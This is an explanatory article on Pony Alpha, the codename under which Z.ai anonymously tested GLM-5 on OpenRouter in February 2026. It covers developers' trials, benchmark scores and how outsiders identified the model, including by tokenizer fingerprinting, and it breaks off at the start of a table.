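# Pony Alpha: the anonymous test of GLM-5 and why AI labs release models without their names

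## What Pony Alpha was and how the anonymous test ran

Pony Alpha was the codename under which the Chinese company Z.ai released an early version of its language model GLM-5 in February 2026. The model appeared on 6 February on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' AI models. It was free to use, and its maker was not named. For five days developers gave it programming work, compared it with models they knew and guessed who had made it. On 11 February Z.ai launched GLM-5 and confirmed that it had made Pony Alpha.

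In a stealth release, a company opens an unreleased model to the public under a codename without saying that it made the model. The test ends when the maker or the platform reveals which model the codename stood for. The company gives away expensive computing and forgoes whatever its name would have brought in, so it presumably expects something in return. Developers who do not know whose model they are using may judge it more fairly. Their work also supplies data on how people use the model and puts a realistic load on the servers, and the mystery draws attention that an ordinary launch might not. People disagree about how much each of these motives explains, and Pony Alpha is one of the better documented cases for testing them.

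### The company, the platform and some terms

TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes Z.ai as the international brand of Zhipu, which also calls itself Zhipu AI. The company's registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd., and it listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange under that name on 8 January 2026, according to CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster. Pony Alpha went online four weeks later. Z.ai has ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the title page of the GLM-5 technical report lists both. Z.ai's family of language models is called GLM, and the version before GLM-5 was GLM-4.7, from December 2025.

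OpenRouter is a model gateway, a service that lets developers use models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through one account and one interface. Using those models directly requires an account with each company and slightly different code for each. With OpenRouter, developers can switch models by changing the model's name in the request. OpenRouter also collects data on how millions of developers use the models, according to Contrary Research, a firm that publishes company profiles. The shared interface and the usage data both suit a stealth release. Developers can try an unknown model in about a minute, and because their requests go through OpenRouter, they never deal directly with the company that runs the model.

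Pony Alpha had a context window of 200,000 tokens, or very roughly 150,000 English words. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models read and write, and companies bill by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A window of that size matters most for coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Each file the agent opens and each error message it receives goes into the window, so a long job can fill it.

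The last term is open weights, which means that a model's weights are published for anyone to download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access. Z.ai had published the weights of earlier GLM models, but it did not publish Pony Alpha's during the five-day test, so developers could use the model only through services such as OpenRouter and could not inspect it.

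### The listing and Kilo's hint

OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) describes the model in one sentence as "a cutting-edge foundation model" that is strong in coding, agentic workflows, reasoning and roleplay. (Agentic workflows are jobs in which the model acts over many steps, as a coding agent does.) The rest of the entry gives only the size of the context window, the date and a condition. Programmers selected the model by typing the identifier "openrouter/pony-alpha". The part before the slash ordinarily names the maker, as in GLM-5's later identifier, "z-ai/glm-5", but OpenRouter used its own name for Pony Alpha.

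The condition was that whoever ran the model would log every prompt and response, and might use them to improve the model. Users paid nothing, but they gave their prompts, and often their code, to a company they could not identify.

Pony Alpha was released on 6 February 2026, the date OpenRouter gives, although CGTN says it appeared on 8 February. A blogger called davedean was already trying to identify the model on 8 February, and *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) reproduces the OpenRouter listing as it then stood, including the line "Created Feb 6, 2026". The copy was made during the test, so OpenRouter can't have changed the date afterwards. Time zones can't explain a two-day difference either. CGTN gives no source for its date, and its article is slightly off elsewhere too, giving GLM-5's score on a well-known coding benchmark as 77.4 percent when Z.ai reported 77.8.

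davedean noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 that week. People online were already saying that GLM-5 would come out in February.

Kilo, the company behind a coding agent named Kilo Code, also offered Pony Alpha to its users, announcing it as a free "stealth model" with the same 200,000-token window as on OpenRouter and nearly the same warning about logging. Kilo disclosed far more about the model than OpenRouter did. It said the model came from "one of our most popular lab partners", which it could not name, and described Pony Alpha as "a specialized evolution" of an existing open-source model, one of the "most beloved" from any "global lab". Kilo said that people who used AI for coding every day might recognise its DNA. One reader commented on the post, "guess it is GLM 5".

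That was a considerable hint. "Open-source" here means open weights, so anyone who took the phrase at face value could rule out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. That left GLM, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and a few others. Kilo's users were better placed than most to narrow the field further, since GLM-4.7 had been among the most popular models on Kilo since December, as the company wrote after the reveal. Developers who used Pony Alpha in Kilo Code therefore had a fairly good clue to its identity from the start, while those who found it on OpenRouter had only a one-sentence description.

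The hint was also partly misleading. "A specialized evolution" of an existing model suggests a retuned GLM-4.7, but GLM-5 is a new model about twice the size, which Z.ai trained from scratch on more text. It is unclear whether Kilo knew this. Its post was partly an advertisement, with a joke about the Pony Express and a suggestion that readers use Pony Alpha to win Kilo League, a competition among its users. Kilo promised "snappier inference", meaning faster answers, but after the reveal it passed on a finding by another company, WaveSpeedAI, that GLM-5 had some trouble with delays. Kilo was open about the purpose of the test, at least as it concerned users. It wanted to see how developers pushed the model's limits "before we move it out of stealth".

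### How much traffic the test drew

The most repeated figure about the test is that Pony Alpha processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day. It comes from *GLM-5*, a post by the AI researcher Maxime Labonne on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, which also hosts blogs. Labonne gives no source. OpenRouter's page for the model has a section for token volume over time, but the page's text contains no first-day total, so the figure is best attributed to Labonne rather than OpenRouter. The figure is plausible, because Longport, a financial news and brokerage site, reported at the launch that Pony Alpha had topped OpenRouter's popularity chart. A model would need traffic on about this scale to rank first.

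*State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's traffic by the venture-capital firm a16z, put the platform's total at more than one trillion tokens a day in late 2025. If Labonne's figure of 40 billion tokens in a day is right, Pony Alpha took somewhat less than 4 percent of a day's traffic at that level, a large share for one anonymous model among hundreds. Forty billion tokens a day averages about 460,000 a second, and real traffic has peaks well above its average.

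The first-day token total is a poor guide to how many people took part. A coding agent normally sends the whole history of a job back to the model at every step, so the same text is counted repeatedly. An agent that works with 50,000 tokens of files and history for 100 steps would use five million tokens, and 8,000 such jobs would account for the entire first-day total. A few thousand enthusiasts running agents could have produced that figure, and so could a much larger crowd asking short questions.

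List prices suggest that a day of free access cost Z.ai, which had recently gone public, a modest sum. At launch, the company charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for GLM-5, according to VentureBeat. At those prices, 40 billion tokens would have cost users between $40,000 and $128,000, probably nearer the lower end because agents take in far more text than they produce. Z.ai also gives a steep discount on input that its servers have recently processed, which would lower the bill further. The company has not published its own costs.

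### The reveal and the launch

The reveal coincided with the launch of GLM-5, but sources disagree by a day on the date. CGTN places both late on 11 February, and Longport also gives that date. GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026), an English digest of Chinese news that translates Zhipu's name as "Wisepilot", dates the company's notice on the social network Weibo to 12 February.

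Time zones explain this disagreement, though not the one over the start of the test. Beijing is eight hours ahead of Greenwich and, in winter, sixteen hours ahead of California. The accounts all fit a launch around midnight in Beijing, with the Weibo notice following on the 12th while most of the world was still on the 11th. Records from outside China also fit this timing. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware and computing, found in Hugging Face's own data that GLM-5's repository was created there on 11 February. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had tried the model by the end of that day. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5*, asked it through OpenRouter for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and noted that the weights were already available. By the calendar outside East Asia, the anonymous phase ran from 6 to 11 February.

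Z.ai said in its Weibo notice that the "Pony" model on OpenRouter had been GLM-5, and that many developers had used it since the anonymous launch to build "truly usable, enjoyable, and deployable applications". OpenRouter put a similar note at the top of the old listing, with a link to the launched model. Kilo published its own announcement, *The Secret is Out*, and kept offering GLM-5 free for a limited time. Kilo also wrote that the AI world had been buzzing about Pony Alpha "for the past few weeks", but the test had lasted only five days. For many close observers, the news mostly confirmed what they had suspected, and VentureBeat reported it as settling existing rumours.

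In the "Easter Eggs" section of Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, the GLM-5 Team (2026) calls the anonymous release "a bold decision" and says its purpose was to get feedback free of brand bias. The team's account makes clear that Z.ai planned the release, though some users had supposed during the test that Pony Alpha was a leak from another lab.

When Z.ai revealed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, it also released the weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. They came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Developers who had liked Pony Alpha could now download their own copy, but few could run it. Willison puts the files at 1.51 terabytes, and Labonne estimates in a post on Hugging Face that even a compressed version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Most people kept using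 the model over the internet, as they had during the test, but now they normally had to pay. Subscribers to Z.ai's most expensive coding plan got GLM-5 immediately, and the company promised it to the middle tier within five days.

### The model behind the codename

GLM-5 is a text-only model with 744 billion parameters, of which it uses about 40 billion on any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing step sends each token to a few of 256 sub-networks, or "experts". This gives it the capacity of a very large network with computation closer to that of a small one. GLM-4.5, from the previous year, had 355 billion parameters and used 32 billion at a time. Z.ai also changed how the model handles long texts. In ordinary attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, a language model compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square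 of the length. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from another Chinese lab, in which a quick first pass picks out the relevant earlier tokens and the full calculation runs only on those. The GLM-5 Team reports that this reduces the work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences. The team trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens and lengthened its context window in stages from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. It then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, first on reasoning problems and then on agents' tasks. The emphasis throughout is on long coding jobs. The report's subtitle describes a move from "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in a sentence or two and accepts the result, to "agentic engineering", where the model plans and carries out a series of changes to a large body of code. One of the team's own tests chains such changes together, so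 that a careless early edit can break later steps.

The model's successors came quickly. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 share its public repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026 and GLM-5.4 on 23 November. According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), GLM-5.4 can also process images.

OpenRouter's note describes Pony Alpha as "an early testing version of GLM-5", though nearly everyone, including Z.ai, says it was GLM-5. A lab saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints a week apart can behave much alike or differ noticeably on particular tasks. Pony Alpha may have been the same checkpoint that Z.ai launched, an earlier one, or the same weights under different settings. The GLM-5 Team does not say which in its account of the test. Outsiders could once have settled much of the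 question by giving both models the same prompts, but OpenRouter now sends users to GLM-5 instead, and Z.ai never published weights under the name Pony Alpha.

The difference may well be small. It matters mainly when someone compares a developer's impression from the first weekend with a benchmark result for the finished model. The team recorded one of its published scores, on a test of economically useful office work, on 15 February, four days after the reveal. A developer who judged Pony Alpha on the 7th may have been using a different, though closely related, version of the model that earned that score.

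## How developers judged Pony Alpha

Developers usually compared Pony Alpha with Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's best model until Opus 4.6 came out in the week of the test. Enthusiasts thought the free model was about as good. Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5 largely support that view for short, self-contained coding jobs. GLM-5 was clearly behind Opus 4.5 on longer work, where a model had to finish an entire project or make a series of changes to the same code. *I Tested GLM5 Pony Alpha* (Mejba Ahmed, 2026) describes a detailed trial from those five days that consisted almost entirely of short jobs.

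### Popularity and enthusiasm

Some of Pony Alpha's reputation rested on its traffic. It reportedly processed 40 billion tokens on its first day, and Ahmed found it at number ten on OpenRouter's programming leaderboard about a day after its release. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, so its charts measure use rather than quality. A coding agent that fails and retries four times adds more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. A free model also attracts people who only want to try it out. A better measure would be how many developers still chose Pony Alpha on the fourth day over a model they already paid for.

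Pony Alpha drew enthusiastic praise, but it was hard to trace to particular results. On 8 February davedean cited online reports of high-quality output as one reason for thinking that the model was GLM-5, but didn't describe any of them. After the reveal, a reader commenting on Kilo's announcement praised how structured the model's reasoning felt and wrote of "more first-pass correctness", without naming a task. The boldest claim is in *Model Overview and Speculations*, a set of unsigned and undated notes that seem to summarise a video. According to the notes, which give no scores and describe no trial, the model reportedly "crushes" Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks and equals it on agentic tasks.

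In *GLM-5*, Z.ai's team writes that Pony Alpha "became a sensation" within days, and that developers noticed how well it did at complex coding, agentic workflows and roleplay. OpenRouter's listing had already advertised those strengths, along with reasoning, so the team may have based its summary partly on the listing as well as on users' reports. The team counted users' guesses about who had made the model, but it published no count of good and bad results and mentions no complaints.

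### Ahmed's three days of tests

Ahmed, who builds web applications with AI, tried the model on OpenRouter for most of three days and published the results on 10 February, the day before the reveal. By then Ahmed was convinced the model was GLM-5. The article is more useful than general praise because it describes each task and lists what went wrong.

The first task was an animated butterfly in SVG, a format that describes drawings in code. Pony Alpha gave it layered, translucent wings and a slightly irregular wingbeat. Ahmed found the colour smoother and the outlines more refined in a butterfly that Opus 4.6 made from the same prompt. Ahmed's impression was that Pony Alpha was "maybe 85% of the way there". Pony Alpha also drew a mechanical watch whose gears meshed and turned at the right relative speeds.

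Ahmed then asked for a home page for an invented AI company, with an animated background, a pricing table that switched between monthly and annual rates, rotating testimonials and a contact form that checked what people typed. All of these features worked, and Ahmed called the code "production-quality". However, some of the JavaScript was redundant, and on phones the navigation menu disappeared behind the main banner. When Ahmed asked for the testimonials to go above the prices, the model also adjusted the animations and colour transitions to suit the new order.

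The most ambitious single prompt was for an imitation operating system that would run in a web browser, with a desktop and at least five working applications. Pony Alpha produced windows that users could drag, resize and minimise, a paint program, a system monitor and a playable Minesweeper. Ahmed won two of his three rounds of Minesweeper. The weather forecast was invented and the built-in browser could not open real websites, but real forecasts and browsing were hardly possible under the prompt. The smaller, actual faults were a dark-mode switch that did nothing, windows that could slide off the screen, and a paint eraser that left marks behind.

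Pony Alpha's three-dimensional work was less consistent. Ahmed found its simulation of the solar system fast and accurate, and the model added Saturn's rings without being asked. Its Minecraft-style game had working terrain and let the player break and place blocks, but the surfaces flickered where sections of the landscape met, and new blocks sometimes attached to the wrong side of old ones. When Ahmed asked for a second version, the model fixed the flickering and improved the colours, but blocks still attached to the wrong side, and two now occasionally appeared at once.

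Ahmed concluded that Pony Alpha rivalled Opus 4.5 at coding on certain tasks and might be the best open-source coding model Ahmed had used, but that the newer Opus 4.6 was still better. Ahmed advised against using Pony Alpha for precise numerical work and for jobs with many steps and tools, because it was less polished over several turns than in a single pass. It also sometimes wrote variable names and comments in Chinese unless the user asked for English.

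The article has limits as evidence. Ahmed reports one result per prompt, apart from the second Minecraft version, and a language model can answer the same request well one time and poorly the next. The butterfly is the only one of these tests for which Ahmed describes a side-by-side comparison with another model. Ahmed also says that the model handled 150,000 tokens of existing code with "coherent understanding throughout", but doesn't say what questions it answered about that code. The article gives two accounts of how Ahmed first came across Pony Alpha, one on OpenRouter and the other in blind comparisons on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers without seeing the models' names. The reported bugs are no less believable for these reasons, but the comparison with Opus 4.5 rests on one developer's judgement.

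### Speed and reliability

Kilo had advertised Pony Alpha as fast and stable. Ahmed also found it quick for such a capable model, and said that delays grew with longer inputs but were still short enough to be practical for development work. *Model Overview and Speculations* gives its speed as about 18 tokens per second and calls that competitive with Opus 4.5 on many providers.

Eighteen tokens a second is comfortable for reading a conversation but slow for generating a program. Ahmed suggested allowing 8,192 or even 16,384 tokens for a complete application. At that speed, an answer that used the full allowance would take between seven and a half and fifteen minutes. Part of that time would go to reasoning, which Pony Alpha wrote out before it answered. According to the same notes, users could choose how much of the token allowance went to reasoning, from roughly 20 percent at the lowest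 setting to 80 percent at the highest. Two people who used different settings could therefore have had quite different waits, and perhaps answers of different quality.

Delays add up for coding agents. At 18 tokens per second, an agent that wrote 500 tokens at each of 100 steps would spend about 46 minutes on writing alone, not counting time to read files and run tests. This may be part of why a developer who tried one prompt at a time could call the model fast, while Kilo reported after the reveal that WaveSpeedAI had found some problems with delays in GLM-5. The notes don't include the time of the 18-token measurement, and speeds on a free, crowded service can change from hour to hour. Neither Ahmed nor the notes mention an outage, but two accounts aren't enough to rule one out.

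### GLM-5's scores in February 2026

Z.ai tested GLM-5 on public benchmarks and on its own private set, CC-Bench-V2. The scores below are percentages, as of February 2026.

| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| CC-Bench-V2, complete HTML projects | 38.9 | 35.4 | 52.2 |
| CC-Bench-V2, complete React projects | 34.6 | 17.2 | 39.7 |
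| CC-Bench-V2, complete Vue projects | 32.7 | 24.5 | 46.9 |
| CC-Bench-V2, server-side tasks | 25.8 | 19.6 | 26.9 |
| CC-Bench-V2, finding the right file | 65.6 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
| CC-Bench-V2, chained tasks | 52.3 | 43.0 | 61.6 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. GLM-5 scored 3.1 points lower than Opus 4.5, a difference of about fifteen problems. Someone who used both models for a weekend probably wouldn't notice a difference of that size, so "Opus-level" is a fair description of GLM-5 on this test.

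The problems in SWE-bench Verified have been public for a long time, however, and models may have been trained on them or their solutions. SWE-rebench largely avoids this by continually collecting new problems from GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. All the models scored far lower on it. GLM-5 was 1.7 points behind Opus 4.5, with published margins of error of about one point for each model, so the test doesn't clearly separate them. But Opus 4.6 scored 52.9 percent, nearly eleven points above GLM-5. It was therefore reasonable to call GLM-5 "Opus-level" in comparison with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but wrong in comparison with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had just released.

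SWE-rebench also gives little evidence that GLM-5 was better than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, which scored less than a point lower, well within the margin of error. When each model had five attempts at every problem, GLM-4.7 solved 56.3 percent at least once and GLM-5 solved 50 percent. Those percentages fit a set of 48 problems, in which case the difference is three problems and could easily be chance. The GLM-5 Team concludes from these results that the model generalises effectively to new problems, but the results support that conclusion less strongly than GLM-5's four-point gain over GLM-4.7 on the older test would suggest.

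CC-Bench-V2 is closer to the tasks Ahmed set. In its front-end part, a model builds a website or web application from a list of requirements, using HTML, the basic language of web pages, or toolkits such as React and Vue. An AI agent then opens the result, clicks through it and checks each requirement. GLM-5 met every requirement in 38.9 percent of the HTML projects, compared with 52.2 percent for Opus 4.5. It also trailed Opus 4.5 on the React and Vue projects.

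Z.ai designed and ran this test, so a result that goes against its own model, GLM-5, is easier to believe. The judging agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could conceivably have favoured another Anthropic model. The team had human experts independently score 130 of the checks, and the experts agreed with the agent on 94 percent of them. Most of the disagreements were about how a page looked rather than whether it worked.

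Labonne noted in his launch review that readers also had more general doubts about Z.ai's numbers. Some of the methods invite questions. The team used an instruction prompt tailored to GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model completes jobs by typing commands, GLM-5 scored 56.2 and Opus 4.5 scored 59.3 in the same test program. The team also reports 60.7 for GLM-5 on a version with clearer instructions and describes this as better than Opus 4.5, but gives no score for Opus 4.5 on that version. Secondary accounts added errors. Labonne wrote that GLM-5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, and gave GPT-5.2's score as 75.4. The GLM-5 Team lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0 on its highest reasoning setting, ahead of GLM-5.

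GLM-5 did better in broader comparisons. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it a score of 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. GLM-4.7 had scored 42, and no open-weights model had reached 50 before. On Arena, GLM-5 was the top open model for both text and code, though eleventh overall for text. The GLM-5 Team describes it as roughly equal there to Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Arena voters mostly judge answers to single requests, and many people try out a new model the same way.

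### Why short trials could miss the gap

The front-end results help explain how a developer could see two models' work and judge them equal. The GLM-5 Team counted both the individual requirements each model met and the projects in which it met all of them. Averaged over HTML, React and Vue, GLM-5 met 74.8 percent of requirements and Opus 4.5 met 75.7 percent. But GLM-5 met every requirement in only 35.4 percent of projects, compared with 46.3 percent for Opus 4.5, because its failures were spread over more projects.

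The share of requirements a model meets is easy to confuse with the share of projects it completes. Labonne's review gives GLM-5's "end-to-end correctness" as 74.8 percent, but that is the share of individual requirements the model met. Readers could have thought that it completed three in four projects, when it completed about one in three.

Ahmed's imitation operating system would probably have scored similarly. Most of its features worked, and it would have impressed anyone opening it for the first time. But if the requirements had included a dark-mode switch, the broken one alone would have failed it under Z.ai's stricter count. People trying out a free model have little reason to check every control, so they can miss faults that someone delivering the software to a customer would have to find and repair.

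The team attributes the gap on chained tasks to a different cause, errors that compound from one task to the next. To build this test, the team took real sets of changes that programmers had made to open-source projects and divided each set into a sequence of tasks. The model's code from each task becomes the starting point for the next, and at each stage the team runs the tests for the earlier tasks as well as the current one. GLM-5 passed 52.3 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.5 passed 61.6 percent, which the team calls a "significant gap."

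A nine-point gap on each task can become a larger relative difference over a longer job. If each task were independent, GLM-5 would pass five in a row about 4 percent of the time at those rates, and Opus 4.5 about 9 percent. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the tasks are not really independent, and a bad early edit makes later failures more likely.

A single prompt can't reveal this because it has no later steps for a mistake to spoil. The closest example in Ahmed's trial was the second version of the Minecraft game, in which the model fixed one fault, left another and created a third. This is only one example from one game, but the chained test counts this kind of result, which a first impression misses. Ahmed's warning about multi-step work also fits Z.ai's measurements, though the article doesn't describe the agent jobs behind it. The early reactions to GLM-5 that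 Labonne summarised after the launch fit those measurements too. Users found that the model followed instructions well but trailed Claude in "situational awareness", roughly its grasp of the task's context, and their informal trials had mixed results.

GLM-5 did well on other long tasks, so length alone was not the problem. It was slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 at finding the right file in a large, unfamiliar body of code, which can take many steps. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a vending-machine business for a year, GLM-5 ended with $4,432, against $4,967 for Opus 4.5 and $2,377 for GLM-4.7. A wrong turn in a search wastes some time, and a simulated business may recover from a bad week. But faulty code stays in the program until someone notices it, and later code may depend on it.

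All these scores are for GLM-5 as launched, while OpenRouter described Pony Alpha as an early testing version. None of the testers quoted here compared the two. Ahmed thought the official release might fix some of the minor faults but published too early to check. Ahmed's article quotes several prompts in full, so anyone can still give them to GLM-5 and look for the same faults. But most of the prompts have only one Pony Alpha result, so it would be hard to tell a real improvement from ordinary variation between answers.

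Z.ai's later models did much better. Willison reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that by June 2026 GLM-5.2 led the open-weights models on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index and ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Arena's web-development leaderboard. According to Tabbit (2026), which makes a program for using AI models, Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and trained it further on longer coding and agent tasks.

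## How outsiders worked out who had made it

Many developers had identified Pony Alpha before Z.ai confirmed on 11 February that it had made the model. On the 8th, two days after the model appeared, davedean named GLM-5 as the likely answer, and by the 10th Ahmed was convinced that it was GLM-5. Labonne recalled after the launch that people had also suggested DeepSeek V4, xAI's Grok 4.2 and a version of Claude.

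The best clues were those that would have been surprising if another company had made the model. The codename was very weak evidence by that standard. The expected launch date and the traces of GLM-5 in public code were somewhat stronger, but they were evidence about GLM-5 rather than Pony Alpha. The model's style and its answers about its own identity came from Pony Alpha itself, but both were easy to misread. Token counts were clearly the best evidence, because they depend on the tokenizer, which differs between most companies' models and which an operator would have to disguise deliberately.

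### The name, the launch date and public code

The name Pony Alpha did little to identify the lab behind the model. Some people took "Pony" as a reference to the Chinese Year of the Horse, which began on 17 February 2026, eleven days after the model appeared. But any Chinese lab could have made the same reference, and Kilo's announcement played on the American Pony Express instead. "Alpha" didn't help either, because several labs have used it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) lists Quasar Alpha from OpenAI, Sherlock Think Alpha from xAI and Hunter Alpha from Xiaomi. The zodiac would also have been no help in August 2026, when Z.ai tested another unreleased model on OpenRouter as Ox Alpha, since the last Year of the Ox was 2021.

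The launch date was a better clue. On 8 January Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, wrote in an internal letter that the company would soon release GLM-5, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Tang gave more hints over the following weeks, and by early February people expected the model around the Chinese New Year. *Inside GLM-5*, from the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.2 as also due in those weeks, so the timing alone fit at least four Chinese labs. Ahmed added that Z.ai had also put out GLM-4 under another name weeks before its launch, but did not give that name.

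Public code showed that GLM-5 was nearly ready. Many companies run language models with vLLM, an open-source program that needs new code whenever a model has an unfamiliar design. Pull request 34124, a public proposal for such code, added support for GLM-5 before Z.ai had announced the model. Readers of the code learned that GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention and had 78 layers, 256 experts and a context window of about 202,000 tokens. They estimated that it had 745 billion parameters, with about 44 billion active at once, and both figures were close to those Z.ai later published. The release notes for vLLM 0.16.0 list GLM-5 under the same pull request number, which confirms that the request was genuine.

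None of this identified Pony Alpha. The main link between the code and the anonymous model was a context window of roughly 200,000 tokens, which was also the usual size for Anthropic's Claude models. Still, the leaked figures were soon attributed to Pony Alpha. Ahmed's table of specifications lists about 745 billion parameters, with 44 billion active, the same numbers as in the code. Nobody could have measured those by sending prompts to OpenRouter. The figures were correct for Pony Alpha only if it was GLM-5, so they weren't evidence that it was.

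### Style

Labonne says Pony Alpha's output style resembled that of earlier GLM models, one of several clues that pointed to Z.ai, and *Inside GLM-5* mentions similar formatting habits, but neither gives examples. Ahmed gives more specific evidence: Pony Alpha's code sometimes contained Chinese variable names and comments. These make a Chinese lab more likely than an American one, but they don't help much in choosing between Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

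A later count of emoji had the same weakness. Ben Davis, an independent researcher, examined Ox Alpha's answers in August. 李 reported the results for a Chinese financial news site in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none in the same setting. That rate was close to that of GLM models, but also to Qwen's.

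Drawings can be more distinctive. Willison has asked well over a hundred models for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The request doesn't specify details such as the colours, the background, the bird's pose or the shape of the bicycle frame, and models from one family tend to make similar choices. Willison (2026) wrote in November that model families have "a definite signature" in these drawings and that the pelicans had been useful for guessing who made stealth models on OpenRouter. Claire Vo, who runs an AI service for product managers, found that people abusing its free trial were also asking for the pelican, and Willison presumes they were trying to find out which model the service used.

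On launch day, GLM-5 drew Willison a very good pelican on a bicycle whose frame was "a wonky red triangle". Someone who had saved a few of Pony Alpha's pelicans could have compared them with GLM-5's, preferably using several drawings from each because a model rarely draws the same picture twice.

But a model family's style can change suddenly. When Willison compared pelicans drawn by four generations of GLM, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 had a distinctive style, while GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 drew much more like OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He called the change between 5.2 and 5.3 "pretty stark". Anyone using the older pelicans to identify an anonymous GLM-5.3 would probably have ruled out the right company. Stealth models are usually new versions, and a new version is when style is most likely to change.

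### Asking the model

Some users asked Pony Alpha what it was. According to *GLM-5 Emerges First, Built on DeepSeek Tech, Triggering a 40% Stock Surge*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning (2026), they first replaced the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message) with a blank one in OpenRouter's chat window. Then they asked, "What model are you?" Pony Alpha answered that it was GLM-5, and the blog called this "100% Confirmation". Labonne also says the model identified itself as GLM "under certain prompts".

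The answer was right, but asking a model who built it is a poor method. A language model cannot look up which company built it, so it answers from patterns it learned in training and the instructions it has been given. Developers usually train a model to give its own name, but the web is full of conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and a model trained on such text may repeat it. Xi notes that models from Ox Alpha's family have called themselves Claude when people ran them on their own machines.

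The operator can also decide what the model says. Users made about 300 attempts to get Ox Alpha to reveal its maker, and according to Xi, none produced a credible answer. After Z.ai announced that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, Xi put the same questions to the public version, both through OpenRouter and on Z.ai's own service, and it answered that it was GLM, from Z.ai. Z.ai had evidently suppressed that answer during the test.

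A model that gives its name correctly may still get other details about itself wrong. Xi sent eight standard questions three times each to GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the actual size. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three answers were not all the same, and nothing in the answers reliably distinguished the two versions.

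Pony Alpha's claim to be GLM-5 is somewhat stronger evidence than a claim to be Claude would have been. Little text written before February could have shown an assistant calling itself GLM-5, so the model was unlikely to have picked up the name by accident. A hidden instruction or a leading question could still have produced it. People who got a vague or different answer had less reason to post a screenshot, and Labonne's phrase "under certain prompts" suggests that the model did not always name itself.

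### davedean's token test

davedean avoided these problems by measuring something that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Every language model has a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens by means of a fixed list of pieces, called its vocabulary. Common words usually have an entry of their own, and the tokenizer builds rarer ones from several smaller pieces. Companies draw up these lists from different samples of text and under different rules, so the same sentence may come to nine tokens in one family of models and eleven in another. A given tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way. Companies tend to keep a tokenizer for years, partly because a model learns a separate set of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. And because companies bill by the token, a service normally reports the number of tokens with each answer. OpenRouter did so for Pony Alpha even though it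 was free.

The reported token count is too high to use directly, because it includes the system prompt and any other hidden text that the operator adds. davedean shows how to correct for this with an invented example, in which the prompt "Hello" comes to 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" to 2,018. The hidden text adds the same number of tokens both times, so "elephant" must account for the extra four. A tokenizer with a single entry for "elephant" would have added only one. Inferring a model's family from measurable traces like this is called fingerprinting.

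davedean wrote a short program that sent 17 strings to Pony Alpha and worked out how many tokens each one added. Hugging Face hosts the tokenizers of many open models, so the program could count the same strings with the tokenizers of GLM-4, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. GLM-4 gave the same count as Pony Alpha on 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen2.5 on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each.

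Those totals make the rivals look closer than they were, because all four tokenizers matched Pony Alpha on six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", the word "indivisibility" and a row of ten letter a's. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched 10, Qwen2.5 matched 5, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched 4 each. The table gives the token counts for those 11.

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
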